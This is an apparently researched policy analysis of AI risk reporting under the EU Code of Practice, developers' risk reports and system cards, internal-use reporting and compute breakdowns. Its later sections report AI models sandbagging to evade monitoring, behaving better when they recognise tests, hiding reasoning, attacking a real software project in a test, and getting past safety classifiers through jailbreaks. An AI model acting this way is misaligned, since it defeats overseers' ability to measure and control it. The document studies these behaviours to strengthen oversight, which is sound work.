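In the first run of the laboratory test, 30 of the 100 transcripts contained refusals. If the developer could choose which five transcripts to send, it could easily pick five without a refusal. If the five were drawn at random instead, the chance that none contained a refusal would be (70 × 69 × 68 × 67 × 66) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96), or 16 percent. In the other 84 percent of cases, the AI Office would see at least one refusal and could ask how the developer had scored it.

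Five samples are too few to reliably reveal rare behaviour. If a model shows signs of evaluation awareness in 5 percent of a large number of test runs, five random transcripts have only a 23 percent chance of including at least one such run (1 − 0.95⁵). A 95 percent chance would require 59 transcripts. The Code partly addresses this by letting the AI Office request a "sufficiently large" number of further samples. Developers must also send any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, even if the random draw misses it.

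The protection also depends on who draws the sample. The Code leaves this to the developer and does not explain how to prove that a sample is random. In the example, a dishonest company that kept drawing new sets of five would need only about six attempts on average to get one without refusals. The AI Office could prevent this with little effort by choosing the question numbers itself after the developer has submitted its results.

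Random samples cannot reveal that a developer has left out a whole test. The duty to report all relevant results is meant to prevent such omissions, and the earlier calculation with five independent tests shows how valuable that duty could be. But the developer is the first to decide which results are relevant. It might dismiss an alarming early run as a faulty pilot, and the AI Office could not challenge that decision without knowing about the run.

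### A verdict as well as the evidence

Measure 3.4 of the Code requires a developer to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, so it is not enough to send the regulator a large collection of results to interpret. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate", a position on a grid of likelihood against impact, or a range of percentages and euros. This flexibility reflects how little anyone knows about the probability of an AI catastrophe, but it also means that one company might call a risk "moderate" when another would call it "critical".

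The developer must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria from its own framework. Measure 4.1 requires it to define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, a developer may use different criteria where tiers are unsuitable.

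A developer must also include a safety margin to account for errors in its tests, improvements in the model after testing, and safeguards that users might get around. If the example developer sets its tier at 50 correct answers with a margin of five points, it would treat a score of 48 as reaching the tier and could not rely on the raw score to call the risk acceptable.

The Code doesn't set the size of the margin or the position of the tier, so two developers could still draw opposite conclusions from the same score, as they can in California. But under the Code, each would have to justify its threshold to the AI Office, which would also have the score. The Office could then ask the developer with the higher threshold why a model that matches expert biologists is not a concern.

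### Less detail for small firms and familiar models

Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may include less detail in their Model Reports to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary. They can also ask the AI Office for help with some evaluation duties. This keeps a company with a dozen safety staff from having to produce the same document as Google, but a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. The Code also says, as a general principle, that detail should be proportionate to risk, which seems a better basis for deciding how much to leave out.

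A separate rule covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, called the safe reference model. A new model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different route to harm, the model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks (apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk), and no known difference between the two models could materially increase the risk.

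A developer that uses the exemption must still submit a Model Report and explain in it why both models meet the criteria. The exemption waives independent outside evaluation, some access for outside evaluators, the published summary and the six-monthly updates. This saves work on, for example, a smaller and cheaper version of a model that the AI Office already knows, where full outside evaluation would probably reveal little.

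The rule has two weak points. First, any model that went on the market before the chapter's publication can qualify as a reference without ever having had a Model Report, provided that the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Second, a similarly safe model can itself become a reference once it has gone through the full assessment and the AI Office has received its report, so small increases in capability can add up. If each of ten successive models were 2 percent more capable than the last, the tenth would be 22 percent more capable than the original. Comparing each new model with the first reference as well as the latest one would prevent this drift.

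### What changed between the drafts

The drafters dropped a set of fixed performance indicators that regulators could have used to measure whether a company was following the Code. In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) told readers not to expect any in the final version and said the draft had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. With fewer fixed indicators, the AI Office depends more on what developers write in their reports.

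The third draft contained 16 commitments on systemic risk, and the final chapter has 10, with much of the reduction coming from mergers. For example, outside evaluation no longer has its own commitment, but an appendix still requires it for most new frontier models. Whistleblower protection weakened more clearly. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who raise concerns, but the final Code lists this only as one example of a healthy risk culture, alongside existing EU whistleblower law. The experts who led the drafting said in their closing statement that legal gaps remained, and recommended a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers.

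Several large developers objected to the finished Code. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the company would not sign because the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google's Kent Walker said that his company would sign, but warned that slower approvals and requirements that exposed trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. xAI praised the safety chapter but objected to other parts, especially the copyright rules. Only some of these complaints concern the amount of detail in risk reports, most directly Google's point about trade secrets.

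### The AI Office starts asking questions

The Act's rules for these models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). For models already on the market, enforcement begins in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for its own tests and require corrective measures. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, compared with California's $1 million per violation. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw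 or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Some requests dealt with safety and others with copyright and transparency.

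The AI Office has also sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, after finding that the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports this, citing the news outlet Euronews, and adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. It is unclear whether the documents included Model Reports. No public finding or fine appears to have followed so far.

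The Code's rules on incidents like these are much stricter than California's. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack by a model, within five days of learning that the model was involved, and later provide a root-cause analysis. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that he also called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

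Few people are available to read all this material. The unit in charge had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, and to pay more and recruit faster to compete for specialists. The AI Office was recruiting more staff this summer (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*).

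A rough calculation suggests that 36 people could read the reports if the number of companies stayed small. Suppose 12 developers each send four reports or updates a year, and two specialists spend three weeks on each. That is 288 person-weeks of work a year, or six or seven full-time staff. But the same experts warned that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's compute threshold within a few years. At 200 reports a year, reading alone would occupy about 27 people, leaving few to run tests or investigate incidents. Whether the AI Office can keep up therefore depends as much on which models the rules cover as on the length of each report.

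### Is the paperwork worth it?

No developer appears to have published what a Model Report costs. The nearest figure in the Code is its suggestion that evaluators have at least 20 business days for most tests. Eight evaluations, each with three people working for 20 days, would take 480 working days, or a little over two years of one person's time. Most of this would be spent on testing, which Article 55 requires however long the report is. A more detailed report adds the work of documenting and explaining the results, plus any outside evaluation and repeat testing for the updates.

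Developers already do some of this work. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's third draft with leading companies' voluntary commitments and practices, and collects passages from the companies' public documents that are relevant to individual measures. Companies can also reduce the burden by referring to documents they have already sent, covering closely related models in one report and reusing assessments that remain valid.

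The objection about leaks is harder to answer. A Model Report can describe a company's unreleased plans, its security measures and the most dangerous abilities of its models. The AI Office will hold such reports from most of the leading developers, which makes the Office an attractive target for spies. EU law requires it to keep the information confidential, and the Code asks only for high-level descriptions of a model's design and future development, but neither rule can undo a leak.

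Officials could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive material on the company's premises. Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, and the AI Office has sought experts' views on embedded evaluations (European Commission's *Call for participants*). On-site reading would preserve the detail and leave fewer copies in Brussels, but it takes more staff time than opening a file.

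A third worry is that detailed rules will tie companies to immature tests. The Code largely avoids this by requiring "state-of-the-art" evaluations without naming particular benchmarks, so a developer can replace a test that has become too easy. It also requires some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which gives safety teams a reason to look beyond scored tests. The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years. Some reporting rules could still become outdated. Five samples may suit a multiple-choice test, but an agent's attempt to break into a computer network can take thousands of steps, and five records of such attempts could be very long without being representative.

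This freedom to choose tests makes results harder to compare. GovAI finds that developers use different methods, human baselines and formats to evaluate biological risk. One company might compare its model with doctoral students and another with senior virologists, and an official who read both reports in full still could not tell which model was more dangerous. A few shared tests, which the AI Office would replace as they became outdated, would help more than longer descriptions of different tests.

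Martino Lena argues that technical findings also hide important choices, such as when a company decides to stop testing. The example developer might try stronger prompts until its model scores 48 and then stop, knowing that a few more attempts could take the score past 50. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The Code partly does this, since signatories must keep records of the key decisions in their risk assessments, but the AI Office sees these records only if it asks.

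The public will see much less than the AI Office. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A published summary needs to include only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, which is close to what California requires.

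## What developers' published reports let outsiders check

Some frontier developers already publish far more than California or New York requires. Their system cards describe new models, and their company-wide risk reports also cover models used only internally. Tracing one claim in each document back to its evidence shows how much a reader can check before having to trust the company.

### Anthropic's "very low"

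Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, is about 100 pages long and gives a separate verdict for each of four threat models. One verdict is that the risk of individuals or small groups using Anthropic's models to make known chemical or biological weapons is "very low but not negligible".

The evidence includes a controlled trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and the other group had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the plans written with Claude an average score of 63 percent, plus or minus 13 points, and the control group's plans 25 percent. The Claude group's average was about 2.5 times the control group's. Anthropic's threshold for requiring stronger safeguards was 2.8 times.

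Readers can use these figures to test the comparison. A score 2.8 times the control group's would be 70 percent, which is within the 13-point margin. The trial therefore could not show that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic did not rely on the trial to show this, and it gave the model the stronger safeguards.

According to a note in the same table, the trial used Claude Opus 4, which is older than Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the report. Anthropic says it saves these expensive trials for weaker models, for which it still has to decide what safeguards are necessary. It compares its strongest models using cheaper automated tests. On one of these, a virology task, Opus 4.6 scored 0.912 against a threshold of 0.8.

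The verdict therefore depends mainly on the safeguards. The most important are classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the classifiers on a range of questions. It wrote that it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025, but that fixing the privately discovered ones had taken longer than it hoped.

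Here readers can no longer check the claim, because Anthropic did not give the repair times and it removed some details about the jailbreaks for public safety. It also redacted an entire section on safeguards and one of the routes by which an attacker might get help.

The report did describe who could use the models without classifiers. A life sciences company had up to 10,000 exemptions, a few hundred other users also had exemptions, and American officials with security clearances could use a separate government version. In its second risk report, in August, Anthropic disclosed that this list was incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts that the classifiers had also been off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned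 off the classifiers also turned off traffic logging.

Anthropic had not considered these platforms when it wrote the February report. It has now changed that report's verdict to "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this change a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

The August report gives much more detail about how Anthropic looked for harm. Another Claude model searched every message people sent through the platforms and flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from safety tests. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the safety tests chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A reader can follow each step, but these counts do not show how many dangerous conversations the first search missed. Estimating that would require reading a random sample of the conversations the model did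 not flag.

A complete list of the ways people could access each model, with the safeguards active on each, might have exposed the gap in February where more test results would not have, because whoever compiled the list would have had to ask about the contractors.

### OpenAI and Google: where the thresholds come from

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "High" but not "Critical" for biology and chemistry. A model rated High could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. A model rated Critical could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention.

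Readers can check the first half of this verdict fairly well. OpenAI used four laboratory tests and compared the model with human experts on each.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Raw score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that experts rarely write down | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
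| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

In the third test, the raw score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, well below the threshold. But the model refused or only partly answered another 16 questions. Counting these as correct gives 90 percent, which OpenAI treats as a cautious upper bound. Leaving them out gives 38 out of 44, or 86 percent. Both adjusted scores are above the threshold, so a reader can confirm that the conclusion does not depend on which adjustment OpenAI chose.

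SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra before its release, left refusals out of its scores. The system card therefore contains scores adjusted for refusals in two different ways, and a reader who skipped the explanation might compare them directly.

The second half of the verdict is harder to check. OpenAI used four other tests for the Critical level, and Astra fell short of the threshold on all of them. OpenAI acknowledges that setting a threshold is difficult for three of the tests. It based those three thresholds partly on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, but the card does not show what each expert recommended. On the fourth test, which involves predicting how well altered viruses package their genetic material, Astra scored 0.528, which is below the threshold of 0.6 but would have exceeded a threshold of 0.5.

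Three of these tests use unpublished experimental data. This makes it unlikely that the model saw the answers during training, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning the tests.

The card describes a flaw in one test that a table of scores would not have revealed. Astra scored zero on a protein-binding task on which its predecessor had scored 7.6 percent. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that some interim versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test software that each question had only one correct answer. They retired the test partly for this reason.

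Google publishes separate reports on how its models perform under its frontier AI framework. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons-related information, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. It also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment (a model acting on goals its developer did not intend).

Google disclosed that the later Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber capability but not the critical capability level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published terms. This is more informative than "low" because it places the model between two thresholds. But the same statement would be true of a model that had barely reached the alert threshold and of one just short of the critical level. A reader would need the test scores and both thresholds to tell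 them apart.

### Scoring the documents

The STREAM checklist makes this kind of reading more systematic for chemical and biological tests. Reed and colleagues later used it to compare three detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on examples of test material and on the exact elicitation conditions.

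OpenAI's Astra card would do well on many of the checklist's items. It gives the number of questions in each High-level test, describes the human experts and explains how OpenAI treated refusals. It describes the biology questions in general terms but does not quote any. A checklist can establish that a reader has enough information to interpret a test, but a developer could complete every item for a test that had little to do with the danger.

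In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' plans, instead of their reports, against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published all 780 scores, each with supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements.

Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere's lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would have scored 51 percent. The gap between the combined score and the median was widest in governance (75 versus 20 percent) and narrowest in risk analysis (28 versus 17 percent). Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from older industries, but that methods for analysing AI risk may still need to be invented.

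These scores matter for risk reports because a reader needs a company's plan to interpret its test results. None of the companies scored above 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. If a company has not defined acceptable risk, a reader cannot tell from its test results whether it should have stopped.

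The study also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. Anthropic has since changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, as The Next Web reports. Anthropic concedes that its models may significantly help such people, but judges that they do not meet the new threshold. There may be good technical reasons for the change, but a reader who compares verdicts from two different years without knowing about it might mistake a change in wording for an improvement in safety.

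Stelling and colleagues caution that they scored whether a company had made a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. A longer framework has more room for commitments, so a company could raise its score by adding text. Their method also involved subjective judgment, although anyone can check their judgments against the published quotations.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more than risk. Anthropic's entry in the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists the ways the company acquires training data, including web crawling, licensing and generating data with other models. This information matters for copyright and privacy, but outsiders can learn little from it about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

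### Two proposals for reports on internal use

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. They propose one reporting standard for California, New York and the EU. The standard covers the risk that a model might cause harm on its own initiative and the risk that an employee or contractor might misuse or steal it. For each risk, the developer would consider means, motive and opportunity.

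| Danger | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misbehaves | Tests of research and hacking skill; ability to hide its reasoning | Behaviour when it appears to be unwatched; records of past misbehaviour | Permissions; monitoring; attempts to defeat that monitoring |
| An insider misuses the model | Extra help it gives compared with public models; resistance to jailbreaks | Staff vetting; records of security violations | Number of people with each level of access; logging |

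Dividing the argument this way shows which part the conclusion depends on most. Any argument that a model is not capable enough to sabotage its developer's research is likely to weaken as models improve. Arguments about opportunity are strongest when someone regularly tests the controls by trying to get past them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure because a model can behave well in tests while pursuing other goals.

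Developers would also have to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions. If they left out a recommended type of evidence, they would have to explain why it was uninformative, so that readers could tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

This might have helped with Anthropic's contractors, because under the proposal contractors count as insiders and developers would report how many people have each level of access. A blank entry for the feedback platforms would have needed an explanation, but only if Anthropic had remembered to list the platforms.

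How detailed a report must be depends on how much has changed. If a more capable or riskier system largely undermines the previous argument for safety, the developer has 14 days to submit a comprehensive update. Routine quarterly reports mainly need new figures on matters such as access and security incidents, and can cite expensive studies that are still valid.

Full test methods go in a technical annex. Reporting on insider threats goes in a separate confidential annex for the regulator, so that malicious employees cannot read it. Delaney and colleagues also warn that a misbehaving AI system might read whatever the company publishes.

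Under the proposal, a developer need only argue that internal use poses no meaningfully greater risk than AI systems and tools that are already public. This is a weakness because the standard loosens if public systems become more dangerous. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar worry about frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry weaken its standards together. A report would be harder to misread if it also gave the absolute risk. Anthropic's February report tried to do this by also considering what would happen if every developer had similar models and practices.

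Charnock and colleagues propose fifteen questions, in four categories, instead of a structured argument. They also consider how an answer might harm the developer or the public.

The capability questions cover how internal models differ from public ones and how they score on a few benchmarks. Answers could reveal a company's research strategy, and news of rapid progress could push competitors to speed up. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first and the public after a short delay, or publishing only high-level figures.

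The usage questions cover the tasks models perform, how long they work without human direction, and who reviews their changes to the training process. Detailed answers could expose valuable working methods and attract unwelcome scrutiny. The proposed solution is for developers to publish a summary and give the specifics to trusted outsiders.

Developers would describe their safety mitigations and how they have tried to defeat them, but these details could help attackers or a misaligned model evade the mitigations.

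The governance questions cover prohibited uses, staff rules, access, responses to worrying behaviour and how the company reviews its own practices. The access question is probably the most sensitive, since a thief could use a list of people with access to choose whom to target. Delaney and colleagues would put such information in their confidential annex.

Short answers are easier to compare across companies than a long argument. But a developer could answer all fifteen questions truthfully without arguing that its internal use is safe. The Delaney proposal requires developers to make that argument and leaves more room for persuasive writing. A regulator could use the fifteen answers as the evidence section of the argument, which would keep the comparable facts separate from the company's interpretation of them.

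### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness limits what itemised test results can show, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. A developer can therefore report every score honestly and still leave readers with a wrong idea of how the model behaves outside tests.

In a July 2026 cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The UK AI Security Institute investigated and reported in October that when its researchers replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but also stated more often that they were being tested. The newer models may be better behaved, or they may be better at recognising tests, and readers cannot tell which from the lower attack rate alone.

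Suppose a model attacks in 10 percent of runs when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises half its tests, the measured attack rate is 5 percent. If its successor differs only in recognising 90 percent of its tests, the measured rate falls to 1 percent. The developer would report a fivefold improvement even though the danger in real use had not changed. Another 10,000 test runs would make the 1 percent figure more precise but no closer to the attack rate in real use.

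A more detailed report could give separate results for runs in which the model mentioned being tested. In the example, the attack rate in the remaining runs would be 10 percent for both models, and the apparent improvement would disappear.

Such a breakdown only works if the model writes down its suspicion. In September, OpenAI revised Astra's system card to stress that it measures only the reasoning about grading or monitoring that the model verbalises. Astra is also better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. The breakdown could therefore become less useful as models improve.

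The same problem affects tests of dangerous skills. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without being caught. OpenAI did not find that Astra had done this on its biology tests, but a low score is less reassuring when a model can fake one.

In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its tests for misalignment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) objects that it would undermine them much more if a model really were dangerously misaligned. A harmless model that recognises a test has nothing to hide, but a misaligned one does, so the tests may work worst on the models developers most need to catch.

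Evidence from ordinary work can help, since such tasks may look less artificial than a purpose-built test. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But records of real behaviour are useful only if someone notices what is in them. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic ran an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and did not notice until a later review.

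### Does a longer report tell readers more?

Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long. Most news coverage led with the change in its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) did. The Next Web considered the eleven months of missing biological safeguards more serious, but the report disclosed them in a later section. This supports the complaint that long reports make important facts easy to miss. A company can disclose an embarrassing fact and still benefit if few people read that far.

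A short report might have left out the missing safeguards. Readers who saw only the ratings would also not have known that Anthropic had different reasons for changing two of them from "very low" to "low". Anthropic revised the biological rating after discovering a specific failure in its safeguards. It revised the misalignment rating out of extra caution, because recent incidents had made it less certain, though it wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating.

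Mowshowitz was initially sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but changed his mind because the company revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. He still found the August report hard to get through and many of its claims difficult to evaluate from outside. Making a report longer does not make its claims easier to evaluate. The research group METR had access to non-public material when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research, and still found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

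A summary at the front of a report helps only if it includes the important findings and caveats. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) condenses Astra's system card into seven points. It reports some bad news, including the finding that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor, but it omits the High rating for biology and chemistry. The full card's version of the same list also has a sentence about how evaluation awareness limits the alignment results, which the overview leaves out.

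Summaries can also be wrong. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because the executive summary described alignment risk as "low" while the body rated it "very low". The error overstated the risk Anthropic had assessed, so it is unlikely to have been a deliberate attempt to look safer. Readers could spot the contradiction only because the card contained both the summary and the detailed assessment.

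A regulator could fix much of this by requiring the first page of a report to list every verdict, every verdict or threshold that has changed since the last report, the reason for each change, and the page with the evidence. The missing safeguards would then have appeared beside the misalignment rating, however long the rest of the report was. Writing this page would add little work to a 186-page report.

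AI may also make long reports easier to check. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether part of the draft August report misrepresented or omitted anything. In a 24-minute review, the model found the draft largely faithful, but criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the complete redaction of an informative incident. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair.

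Mythos 5 has an obvious conflict of interest when it reviews a report on Claude models, as its own review acknowledged. A regulator could use a different company's model, but would also need the internal records. The published report alone would be enough for a model to catch a contradiction like the one in June's system card, but not to judge whether Anthropic had been right to redact the incident.

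## Compute and research automation: reporting the breakdown

Compute figures can give earlier warning than test scores, because a developer has to commit its chips to a training run or research programme well before anyone can test the result. But most rules that mention compute require only a total, and two developers with the same total can use it very differently.

The difference matters more as AI models take over some of the research that produces their successors. In its November 2026 *Technical primer*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that this automation could speed up progress until it outpaces people's ability to measure new capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. AISI also sees reasons progress could slow.

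### Why a total is easy to report and what it misses

Four numbers give the compute used in a training run: how many chips it ran on, how fast each chip can work, what share of that speed the chips achieved, and how long the run lasted. For example, take 50,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. If they run for 60 days (5,184,000 seconds) at 40 percent of full speed, the total is:

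50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Engineers need these numbers anyway, and the total reveals little about how the model works. But the total is an estimate that depends on how fast the chips are assumed to have run. At 35 percent of full speed, the same run would come to 9.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold, so a developer near the threshold has a reason to prefer the lower figure.

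What the total misses is the purpose of the compute. Suppose two developers each use 10²⁷ FLOP a year and divide it like this:

| Use of compute | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Training models for release | 30% | 20% |
| Experiments designed by people | 55% | 10% |
| Experiments designed by AI | 10% | 60% |
| Running AI agents that help with research | 5% | 10% |

If a typical experiment takes 10²² FLOP, AI designs 10,000 experiments a year at Developer A and 60,000 at Developer B. Fifty reviewers who each check five experiments a week can examine 12,500 in a 50-week year. They could check every AI-designed experiment at Developer A but only 21 percent of those at Developer B, where reviewers would be much more likely to miss a mistake or sabotage by a model.

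With this breakdown, a regulator with time to visit only one of the two companies would know to choose Developer B. The breakdown does not prove that Developer B is making faster progress, because its AI may be running thousands of poor experiments that no human researcher would have bothered with.

### Which operations count

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses another 5 × 10²⁵ to train it further by reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model crosses the 10²⁶ threshold only if the law adds the two stages together, as California's does. If a law counted only the original run, a developer could stay below the threshold by shortening that run and doing more of the training afterwards.

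Other cases are harder to classify. A developer might use 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate its training data with an older model. Whether the new model crosses the threshold depends on whether generating data counts as training.

A threshold for each model also leaves out most of the research. Developer B uses 70 percent of the year's compute for experiments, many of which never become part of a product.

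Thresholds based on money have similar problems. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), defines a developer's AI-related spending to include fine-tuning, security and evaluation as well as training. If a law based its threshold on this definition, spending more on safety testing would move a company closer to being regulated.

### What governments have required

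President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report those clusters. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

In September 2024, while the order was still in force, the Commerce Department proposed a rule, which never took effect, that would have required these reports every quarter. They would have covered the development of frontier models and computing clusters, cybersecurity measures and the results of red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model do something dangerous), according to Insurance Journal (2024). Commerce had first tested its questions in a pilot survey, according to Campus Technology's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes Mandatory Reporting Requirement for AI, Cloud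 Providers* (2024).

Quarterly totals would have shown officials a sudden jump in a company's training activity. They would have revealed little about research automation, because none of the listed subjects required a company to separate experiments designed by people from those designed by AI. That distinction was much less pressing in 2024 than it is now.

The EU still collects totals, using a standard documentation form in its Code of Practice that records the compute and energy used to train each model. Each figure provides a rough check on the other. If one company's model used twice as much energy per operation as similar models on similar chips, the AI Office could ask whether the company had undercounted the operations. But both figures describe a single model, so they do not show how a developer divides its compute among research projects.

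### Proposals for a finer breakdown

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over research and whether people can still oversee it. Two concern compute directly.

The first is how a company distributes its compute across research activities. Automation could shift compute towards internal inference, which means running trained models on the company's own work. But internal inference's share of compute is easy to misread because it can fall while automation increases. If a new model needs a tenth of the compute for each research task and the company gives it five times as many tasks, internal inference uses half as much compute as before. Companies would also need new systems to classify compute jobs by purpose.

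The second is the capital share, or compute spending as a percentage of all research spending. A developer that spends $800 million on compute and $200 million on other research costs, mainly staff, has a capital share of 80 percent. If those figures rise to $2.7 billion and $300 million, the share becomes 90 percent. The increase might be due to AI replacing researchers, but it could also be due to one very large training run or higher chip prices.

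Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together. For example, a rising capital share would be more worrying if the company also employed fewer researchers, let AI make more high-stakes decisions and found more defects in AI-generated work. They consider headcount, compute distribution and capital share relatively easy for companies to track, but checking past AI-generated work for defects takes much more effort.

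*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a federal blueprint that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August, would require some of this reporting. The requirement would apply to developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The duty begins before the developer finishes the model because the planned size of a run counts.

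Each developer would report to the government on the automation of its research every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI borrowed this schedule from the reports that American companies file for investors. The main figure would be the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each of four categories of research. Developers' own estimates, such as how many hours the AI's work would have taken a researcher, could only supplement figures that an auditor can check.

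The reports would also state how much of the AI's work people examine. Because a review rate can be misleading, ARI adds a test of whether the review is meaningful. One condition is that supervisors do not face more output than they can properly assess. Developer B could truthfully report that a human had reviewed 100 percent of its 60,000 AI-designed experiments even if a single employee approved them all in a 2,000-hour working year, with two minutes for each.

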